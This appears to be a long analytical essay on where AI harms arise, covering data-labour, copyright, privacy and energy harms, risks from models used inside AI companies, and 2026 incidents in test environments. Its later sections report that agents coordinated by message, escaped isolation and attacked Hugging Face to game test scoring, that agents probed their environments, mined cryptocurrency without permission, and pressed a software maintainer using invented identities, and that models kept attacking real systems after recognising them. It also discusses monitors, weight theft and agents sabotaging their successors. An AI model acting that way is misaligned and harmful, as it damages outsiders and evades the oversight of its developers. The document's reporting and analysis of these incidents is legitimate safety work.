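Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that both papers include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict and changes of attitude. In the illustration above, the limit would never fall if society recovered 10 points after each disruption. The accumulative hypothesis therefore holds only if damage outpaces repair for a long time. Jedlička doesn't find this reassuring, though, because he thinks the conflict over AI could itself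 be very disruptive.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that people have been able to correct their institutions because the institutions needed them. A strike, for example, works only if the employer can't run the business without the strikers. Technology has usually made life better, but they argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people other work, while AI could compete with people at almost everything. Their reply is good for a late stage, when AI already does most of the work, but less convincing for the years before, when workers and voters still have their power and can see what is coming.

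There is also disagreement about whether the effects are reversible. The Norwegian doctors' experience suggests that an individual's skills can survive a period of relying on AI. But those doctors had first learned to work without it. If a hospital stopped training people that way, eventually none of its staff would have such skills to regain.

There is little direct evidence for either scenario. Liu and colleagues present their experiments as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but having people work on fractions for 15 minutes shows very little about whether citizens will lose control of their governments. The third of the six claims matters most, and it depends on AI replacing human labour on a scale that employment data don't yet show. Workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A long, steep fall in that share would be much better evidence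 than any classroom experiment.

### What a test before release can't measure

Nearly all of this harm would occur in deployment, which fits the claim that AI does its damage in use. Such damage isn't necessarily limited or easy to correct, though people who make that claim often assume it will be. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, humanity loses control of its future through ordinary commercial use of products that work as intended.

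Developers can't find such a harm by testing a model before release, because these tests measure the effect of one use at a time. For many harms that is a reasonable start, since a developer can multiply the average damage per use by the number of uses. For the class of 30, this estimate would have been zero despite the 16 missing angles, because a test with one student would have shown only a better essay.

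Developers can still test for some warning signs. They could ask a model the same question 1,000 times and count the different ideas, or check how well people work after the model is taken away. They can also train it to give students hints. But the amount of harm depends on how many people use the model and whether their alternatives are any different, which nobody knows until after release. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that managing gradual loss of control depends largely on how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

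As with job losses, examining individual users wouldn't reveal the problem, so somebody has to measure the whole group over time. A hospital could have its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI every year and track how many adenomas they find, and an education ministry could track scores on exams that students sit without a chatbot. Both would need results from before AI became common, which get harder to collect with every year of use.

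## Harms from building models: data, labour and energy

A model can harm people before anyone uses it. To train one, companies need electricity, text and images, and workers to label examples. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of who should answer for harm from language models, lists three harms that originate before deployment: exploitative labelling work, leaks of private training data and environmental damage. Book authors would add the copying of their work. These harms don't depend on any forecast about more powerful models.

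### The people who label the data

Data workers sort, describe and rate the examples a model learns from. To train a model to write autopsy reports, people have to annotate thousands of crime-scene images, as Rojas (2025) reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. In Brazil, data work pays less than $2 an hour on average, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes working days of up to 20 hours in Africa and Asia, shifts of 1,000 cases per person, and psychological distress. Even a 20-hour shift would leave 72 seconds per case.

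Kenyan workers who moderate content and train AI have contested their treatment for years. In 2023, Hellerstein's *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* covered moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT who wanted to hold technology companies accountable for the work's effects on them. One of them, whom she calls Wabe, had taught science to university students before he joined Sama, a San Francisco company that then did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. More than 100 former outsourced workers are still seeking accountability for conditions they describe as exploitative, according to Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyans are still underpaid for work on AI training, moderation and sex chatbots, and that the Data Labelers Association is fighting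 for better treatment.

Only part of this work is AI development. Facebook would need moderators to remove violent videos even if nobody trained a model on the results, but labelling violent text so that a chatbot can learn to avoid it is part of development. This safeguard for users can harm the people who build it, because they have to read the violent text to label it.

The Dutch research organisation SOMO describes cases with a closer link to AI. In 2025, workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division reported that their employer, Scale AI, paid them less than the minimum wage and gave them no health insurance or paid leave. In the United States, GlobalLogic reportedly fired workers who were improving Google's Gemini models after they complained about pay and conditions. In January 2026, staff at Covalen in Dublin, whose work for Meta includes AI training,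 went on strike for union recognition and better wages.

These reports show that the harm exists but not how common it is. Journalists, unions and campaigners collected much of the evidence, and workers with a grievance are more likely to talk to them. Low pay is also hard to classify as a harm without something to compare it with. Someone who earns $2 an hour labelling images and would otherwise earn $1 is better off with the job. This doesn't justify paying less than the legal minimum or account for lasting psychological damage.

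Developers could prevent much of this through their contracts. Researchers cited by Tech Policy Press say that developers influence working conditions by cutting costs and setting tight deadlines, even when they don't employ the workers. Raising the pay of 10,000 full-time labellers from $2 to $4 an hour would cost about $40 million a year. That is about 1% of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training in 2025, a figure that the research organisation Epoch AI takes from press reports.

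### Seven million pirated books

The best-documented case of harm to people whose work goes into a model is the subject of a lawsuit against Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the company downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a permanent central library and used some of them to train its models.

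In June 2025, the court ruled that training on the books was lawful "fair use" because it was "exceedingly transformative". Scanning the purchased books was also lawful, because Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with digital ones. But keeping pirated copies in a central library was not fair use, whether or not Anthropic ever trained on them.

The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025. The same court gave final approval in July 2026, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. Authors often have to split each payment equally with their publishers, and the settlement excludes many whose books had no US copyright registration, as Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains. By early September, three law firms had appealed over legal fees, and a class member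 had filed another appeal that could delay the payments.

Both the cause of this harm and the harm itself occurred during development. Anthropic would still have pirated the books if it had never released Claude. The authors didn't allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy, and filters around the model helped to prevent that. The settlement covers only past copying and excludes model output, so the authors can still sue over what Claude writes.

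The size of the harm is less clear. The $3,000 is four times the usual legal minimum, but it doesn't measure what an author lost. Many of the printed books that Anthropic bought were second-hand, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales. The piracy violated authors' rights, but many of them may have lost no income compared with Anthropic buying their books second-hand. They did lose a fee compared with Anthropic paying for a licence. Anthropic asked major publishers about licences in 2024 but let the conversations lapse, while another large technology company soon signed such a deal.

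Some authors object to any training on their books without consent, but the ruling gives them no remedy when a company buys the copies. Their largest loss may come later, if people use Claude to write competing books. That harm would come from using the model, though it depends on training that the court found lawful.

### Private and abusive material

Training data can also harm the people it describes. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat a model's memorisation of private data as a harm of development, and an attacker's extraction of that data as misuse. Suppose a hospital letter appears on a web page by mistake and a developer copies the page. The patient loses some privacy at that point, and much more if a stranger later gets the model to repeat the diagnosis. A filter on the finished product might stop the second harm, but anyone who downloads published weights can run them without the filter.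 Removing the letter before training prevents the stranger from extracting it from the model.

Copying images of child sexual abuse is itself a harm, because every new copy violates the child's privacy again. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported about 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse behind the links in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of image links that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. The images were already online, so most of the responsibility lies with the people who made and posted them. But a developer who downloads such a collection without checking it makes further copies, and the resulting model may also be better at producing new images of abuse. The plaintiffs suing Stability AI and xAI make related allegations about training data.

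### Energy in training and in use

The energy harms of training and inference (running a trained model) can be compared more directly, because a kilowatt-hour from the same power station does the same damage in either stage. Training uses a large amount of electricity before a model has any users, while inference uses a little each time someone uses the model.

Training GPT-4, a model from 2023, reportedly took more than 50 gigawatt-hours, according to Clark's *How much energy does AI actually consume?* (2025). A chatbot query to a frontier model takes about 0.34 watt-hours, a figure that *The IEA Weighs in* takes from a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Use therefore overtakes training after

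50,000,000,000 Wh ÷ 0.34 Wh ≈ 147 billion queries

At a billion queries a day, that takes 147 days. This estimate is rough because it combines figures for an old model's training and newer models' queries.

It also leaves out most of the work of development. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models made up only about 10% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data and other research. If energy use followed the same pattern, development would take 500 gigawatt-hours instead of 50. Agents change the result in the other direction, since each of their tasks takes from several to tens of watt-hours, according to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*. At a billion uses a day, the time until use overtakes development would be:

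| Energy for development | Text queries, 0.34 Wh each | Agent tasks, 10 Wh each |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run only, 50 GWh | 147 days | 5 days |
| All research and development, 500 GWh | 4 years | 50 days |

A company may well replace a model within four years, in which case developing it would have used more energy than answering all its text queries.

Estimates of the actual shares disagree for similar reasons. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites estimates that inference takes as much as 80% to 90% of the computing power used for AI, and the IEA's report finds that energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference". But in 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training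 and about $2.7 billion on inference, so training took about 60% of the combined spending.

Part of the gap may come from what people count as training. If final runs were still a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2025, they took 5% of its total and inference took 50%. Someone who compared only those two would put the share of inference at 50/55, or 91%. The frontier companies also aren't typical. Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, and a firm that only runs other companies' models has no training of its own to power. Most AI electricity worldwide therefore probably goes into use, while at least two of the leading developers devote around half of their computing, or more, to development. (Some inference is also part of development, for example when a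 model generates training data for its successor.)

The IEA's best-known totals cover all data centres, including those that store company records or stream films. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of global demand. Kauf (2026), in the IEA slides *Key questions on energy and AI*, separates the two types of centre. By 2030, consumption triples in centres built for AI and grows by 40% in conventional ones. If A is what the AI centres used in 2025, then

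3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

which gives A ≈ 170 terawatt-hours, or about a third of the total. Using all 485 as a measure of AI's consumption would overstate it almost threefold.

Electricity use causes harm mainly through pollution and, in some places, higher bills. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. Electricity prices can rise where a new data centre forces a region to build power stations and lines, or fall where the grid has spare capacity.

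The energy needed to run a model depends partly on decisions made during its development. Microsoft Research's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates that better models, serving systems and hardware could together cut the energy for inference by a factor of 8 to 20. It also finds that if 10% of queries required long reasoning, total consumption could more than double. Developers can reduce this consumption by training models to reason at length only when a question needs it.

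### Why incident counts miss these harms

Incident databases record events in which an AI system harmed someone. The harms from building models occur when a contractor underpays a labeller, an engineer downloads a pirated book or a power station burns gas, often before the model exists. Some harms have no clear date, and others stay hidden for years. Anthropic first downloaded pirated books in early 2021, but authors didn't sue until August 2024.

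The absence of these harms from the counts is therefore weak evidence about their size. The $1.5 billion settlement is larger than the $893 million that Americans reported losing to AI-linked fraud in 2025. The two sums measure different things, since the settlement resolves legal claims over copying in 2021 and 2022, while the fraud figure is a single year of victims' reported losses. But the comparison makes it hard to treat the harms of development as negligible.

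The harms from building models don't overturn the claim that most harm comes from use. Harms from use can grow with every new user, while a company can train a model once and serve hundreds of millions of people with it. But companies keep training new models, so the harms of development recur. There is no common measure for adding a labeller's distress to an author's lost fee, or for comparing the total with the harm from deepfakes, scams and lost jobs.

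These harms belong to development, even if no company would train a model without expecting customers. If that expectation were enough to make them harms of use, almost every harm from AI would come from use by definition, and the classification would be a poor guide to prevention. A customer choosing between two chatbots can't tell what the labellers earned or where the books came from, while the developer can find out and choose differently. A rule that takes effect at release is too late to prevent these harms, because by then the workers have seen the images and the company has copied the books.

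## Risks from models used only inside AI companies

Developing a model can also endanger people who neither make nor use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that AI companies and outside evaluators, including METR, had focused too much on testing models shortly before release. That approach suits cars, children's toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger customers, so they are mostly harmless before they are sold. But a powerful model may be dangerous while it is still on its developer's servers, because thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended.

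METR accepts that tests before release prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime. But it wants companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, and at the latest before their own staff start using a model widely. It points out that people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the result.

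### Theft of the weights

A test of a model's behaviour does little to prevent the theft of its weights, because only the developer's security protects them.

METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than selling access to it. If customers misuse a model, the company can stop selling access to it, and if employees misuse it, the company can stop using it internally. But if the company stops training, the weights still exist and somebody can steal them. The company could delete them, but few would delete such an expensive model.

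*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one on sale, and may be harder. But the thief may gain more from it. Anyone can pay to use a released model, so stealing one mainly gives the thief freedom from its safeguards and monitoring. Stealing an unreleased model also gives the thief abilities that nobody outside the company has, and that defenders may not know about. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, and a theft in those months would have come before any protection that took effect at launch. More recent models have probably had shorter internal periods.

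### Misuse by employees

Employees might misuse a model for money, out of political conviction or on behalf of a foreign government. They may also have access to a more dangerous version than customers do. Delaney and colleagues describe "helpful-only" models, which developers keep for research without the usual safety filters. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview in a trial of how much it could help people with virology protocols.

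One objection is that a company has far fewer employees than customers, and can vet and supervise its employees. Suppose one person in 100,000 would do serious damage with a powerful model if they had the chance. A company with 100 million customers and 3,000 employees would then have, on average, 1,000 such customers and 0.03 such employees. Its employees would be as dangerous as its customers only if a malicious employee could do about 33,000 times as much damage as a malicious customer.

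Few employees have access to these models, and it is implausible that so few people would do much harm through most kinds of misuse, such as fraud or harassment. This objection is weaker for rare cases in which one person could do extraordinary damage. If an employee copied the weights and gave them to a criminal group, the small number of employees would no longer limit misuse. Stix and colleagues mention another possibility, in which an employee tampers with training data so that later models remain loyal to that employee.

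Supervision also works badly if the person misusing the model runs the company. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the most capable model and gradually start using it for their own ends. A conspiracy normally needs many people, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist, but a small group with enough capable AI agents might need hardly anyone else.

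### Models pursuing unintended goals

Training can reward behaviour that developers don't want, as it did when OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o more flattering. METR worries that a more capable agent with the wrong goals could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. This could happen during internal use or even during training, so a test just before release might come too late.

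An agent used inside an AI company may be able to do more damage than one used by a customer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies often let internal models work with a lot of autonomy, use sensitive systems and affect the development of future models. Delaney and colleagues warn that an agent could, for example, corrupt the data or code used to train its successor. The damage might build up over several generations of models before anyone noticed.

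A company can also have many thousands of internal agents to supervise. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for August 2026. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated system screened every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month.

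Anthropic also reviews what its agents have already done. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes around 50 of them to people. These numbers don't show how well the supervision works, since it may block safe actions and allow dangerous ones. But people see only a tiny part of what the agents do, and the company has to rely on other AI systems to check the rest.

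### AI that helps to build its successor

Stix and colleagues worry most that a company could use its best model to develop a better one, then use that one to develop the next, speeding up progress out of public view. Much of the gain could come from better software, so outsiders who watch for new data centres or large chip purchases might notice nothing unusual.

They illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. If efficiency is E₀ today and improves by a factor of k each year, then after t years it is

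E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ

Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that k is about 3, meaning that each year developers need only a third of the computing power to reach the same performance. They then suppose that AI researchers raise k to 9. Since 9 to the power of 0.5 is 3, a year's improvement would take six months. They call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but progress would be twice as fast in the ordinary sense. Tripling the speed would raise k to 27 and shorten the time for a year's improvement to four months.

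This was a hypothetical example in April 2025, but companies have since made some of it an explicit goal. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as aiming for "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing as making self-improving AI the core of its business plan. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, which is the sort of competitive pressure Stix and colleagues predicted.

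Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the extent of this. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported from the same filing that Claude was writing 90% of its own code by October 2026. Productivity can rise by much less than tenfold when AI writes 90% of the code, because engineers spend only part of their time writing it. If writing code used to take 40% of an engineer's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the engineer would get through about 1.7 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.6). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has guessed that even 90% AI-written code would less than double engineers' productivity, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

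A better measure is how much of the whole research process Claude runs. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no involvement, through assistance, collaboration and leadership, to full autonomy. Anthropic concluded that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work reached at least the collaboration level, and none was fully autonomous.

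Claude judged its own contribution from records that may not show how much thought people put into a task, which is an obvious weakness of the figures. They also measure who did the work, not how much faster it went. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a separate experiment in which Claude matched human researchers' judgement about the next step in difficult research sessions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

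METR tried to measure the effect on the speed of progress. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

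METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.2). This fits Anthropic's statement in August, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The acceleration is therefore probably real and close in size to the one Stix and colleagues imagined, although the two calculations measure progress differently.

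It is less clear how hidden this progress is. Anthropic volunteered many of these figures and gave METR access. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could have helped other developers move faster. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures. A company could therefore hide rapid progress by disclosing less.

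### Are these risks of development?

The use of AI in AI research is well documented, but its possible harms are still mostly forecasts. METR's 2025 post gives no example of a stolen, misused or misbehaving internal model that did serious damage. Stix and colleagues call some of their discussion speculative because outsiders know little about how companies use their models. The best evidence of actual danger comes from 2026, when models broke into outside systems during testing.

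Assessments of current models are fairly reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning. Companies' own assurances are not always well supported. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about these risks, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

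Another objection is that internal use is a form of deployment, even when the company hasn't released anything. An employee who misuses an internal model is using it, and an agent that sabotages a research project does so while working on a real task. Both harms are therefore consistent with the claim that most harm comes from use, though they contradict the narrower claim that the dangers begin when a product reaches customers. Rules that treat internal use as deployment, as some now do, could cover these harms while keeping the distinction between development and deployment.

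Treating internal use as deployment works for a bank that uses its own chatbot, or for an AI company whose model writes its advertising. It doesn't work for a model that trains its successor, because the company is deploying one model and developing another in the same piece of work. If the older model puts a flaw into the newer one, the harm originates in both the deployment of the first and the development of the second. This approach also doesn't cover the theft of a finished model that nobody has used yet, or damage done during training, because both happen before internal use begins.

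### Whether to delay release

Companies and governments often respond to a dangerous model by delaying its release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that this could make things worse unless companies also slow development and internal use. The post's examples are Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and US government restrictions on Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It presents its advice as tentative.

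The argument concerns a possible AI system powerful enough to take control from people. Such a system might do harm only after its release. But if an earlier model had built it inside the company, that model could have determined its goals. By the time the new system was ready for a release test, it might be able to appear safe, and its usefulness would put the company under strong pressure to release it. The best time to prevent the harm would therefore have been while the company was using the earlier model internally.

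The post also argues that delays leave society less informed, because people learn what AI can do largely by using it. If public models are far behind internal ones, voters and governments will prepare for the wrong technology, while a few people inside the company have abilities that nobody else can match. Faster progress makes this worse, since

gap in capability = length of the delay × speed of progress

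A six-month delay used to put public models six months of progress behind internal ones. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, the same delay puts them behind by more than 11 months of progress at the old pace.

According to the AI Futures post, holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse from public release would probably reduce that risk in the short term. The post describes the effect over roughly one to five years as unclear, since public use also reveals dangers and gives more people the means to defend themselves. In the long run, it argues, delay would probably increase the risk because society would be less prepared for much more powerful technology.

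The balance may also differ between dangers. According to the post, attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. But developers can train a model to refuse dangerous biology questions without depriving defenders of much help. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often need the same help, so giving defenders a head start is more useful.

The case for briefly delaying the release of Mythos Preview seems stronger than the post suggests. The post argues that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training because it posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. But a model with its hacking abilities could do enormous damage short of a global catastrophe, and the delay gave Anthropic's partners time to fix security flaws first.

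When a company delays a model's release, it can still give the public much of the information that the release would have provided. Anthropic published a detailed account of Mythos Preview's abilities while withholding the model, and could have published a shorter one when internal use began. METR recommends this kind of disclosure for unreleased models, but accepts that some details must stay secret for security reasons. People learn much less about a model from reading test results than from using it every day, but a government could at least learn from the results that it needs to prepare.

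Releasing a model also helps other AI companies, which can use it for their own research or train their models on its answers. This speeds up the whole industry, which the post calls plausibly the largest disadvantage of early release. The post still proposes that companies release any model that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using it for that purpose themselves. This would reduce the gap between internal and public models, but criminals would get the model at the same time as everyone else. A test before internal use, as METR proposes, could address the dangers inside the company without that drawback. The model would have to pass before internal use starts, because a company that responds to a failed test only by postponing the release is still running the model.

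## Models under test that broke into outside systems in 2026

Testing a model before anyone uses it can harm outsiders if the model can reach their computers. METR had no serious case to cite when it warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before release, but there were several in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an internal security test. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, also during tests.

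### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July.

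The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved.

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most had already cheated to get the right answer to their task, but they expected the scoring software to check how they got it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

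Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to customers that month with more safeguards than the tested version had. These figures are approximate because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they used AI agents that they describe as often unreliable for much of the analysis.

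The agents ran commands on 41 server processes in Hugging Face's live systems, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later account that they accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with this kind of test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models that people download. The company still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

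OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI, whose models were involved, noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it with the attack on Hugging Face the next day.

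### Training that acts on outside systems

Pre-training could not have caused an attack like this, because the model only processes stored text and doesn't act on anything. In reinforcement learning for agents, the model does act. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on an agent called ROME, describes training in which each attempt is a whole task instead of a single response. The model takes an action, such as running a command, receives the result, and repeats this until the task ends. A scoring process rates the attempt only after that.

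The model therefore uses tools during training, sometimes for a long time. OpenAI's training environments, for example, could include a command line, a web browser and a way to install software. Only the isolation around such an environment keeps a training exercise from affecting other people's computers.

The number of attempts also makes rare failures likely. ROME's team trained it on more than a million. Anthropic later found that models had entered an outside organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs, and at that rate a million attempts would include about 43 intrusions. (Anthropic's tests asked models to break into things, so the rate in ordinary training should be lower.)

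Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that ROME's developers, who are affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, found it attempting to mine cryptocurrency without permission during training. This diverted computing power and set off security alarms, according to the OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). The known harm was to the developers, not to outsiders.

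OpenAI found that behaviour related to the Hugging Face attack had appeared in its training runs since May. On 8 May an agent without internet access tried to get it because it needed online files to complete a spreadsheet. On 13 May, two months before the attack, another agent that did have internet access searched for a missing file by using, without permission, a credential that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed. OpenAI reports no damage from this.

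As one of the research model's training runs went on, agents also probed their environments more often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common. Some of these attempts earned high scores, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to do similar things in the security test. If so, the harm came partly from post-training, as it did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

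OpenAI had chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the security test, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing on 7 July.

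### Anthropic's three cases and a British one

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the six intrusions to three incidents, the earliest in April. In each, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional organisation's computers. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

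| Model | Effect on the outside organisation | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put harmful software online that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded it was a simulation |
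| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the newest model stopped. But one run of one model is very little evidence, and the three models had different tasks.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar case in late July. It ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took unauthorised actions directed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

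AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so nothing escaped in this case. Customers could already use versions of both models with safeguards. A test without those safeguards can therefore endanger outsiders even after a model's release.

### Development, accident or deployment?

The attack on Hugging Face seems to show that AI development can harm outsiders directly. The agents were working on a test, not on a task for a customer or an employee. OpenAI had no plan to release the research model that did most of the attack, so a safety check just before release would never have taken place. The best time to prevent the harm was during development. AISI also concludes that harm may arise when capable agents go beyond their authority in internal research, as well as when people misuse public models.

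Others see mostly human error. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. She thinks the idea that the AI went "rogue" obscures the decisions of the people who set up the tests. Anthropic similarly considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were.

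This explanation fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, except for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real system and kept attacking it. It fits OpenAI's case less well. The impossible tasks and the lack of monitoring were failures of the set-up, but the agents also worked around OpenAI's controls. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that the problem may be hard to fix, because it has appeared at several developers that have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

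An incident can, however, be caused by human error and still count as harm from development. If a badly fitted valve in a chemical laboratory poisons the neighbours, the accident is ordinary, but the harm still comes from the laboratory. The disagreement between Mitchell and Hobbhahn matters more for prevention. If Mitchell is right, better isolation and clearer instructions should prevent most such incidents. If Hobbhahn is right, developers also have to change what training rewards, because a persistent agent will look for gaps in whatever isolation they build.

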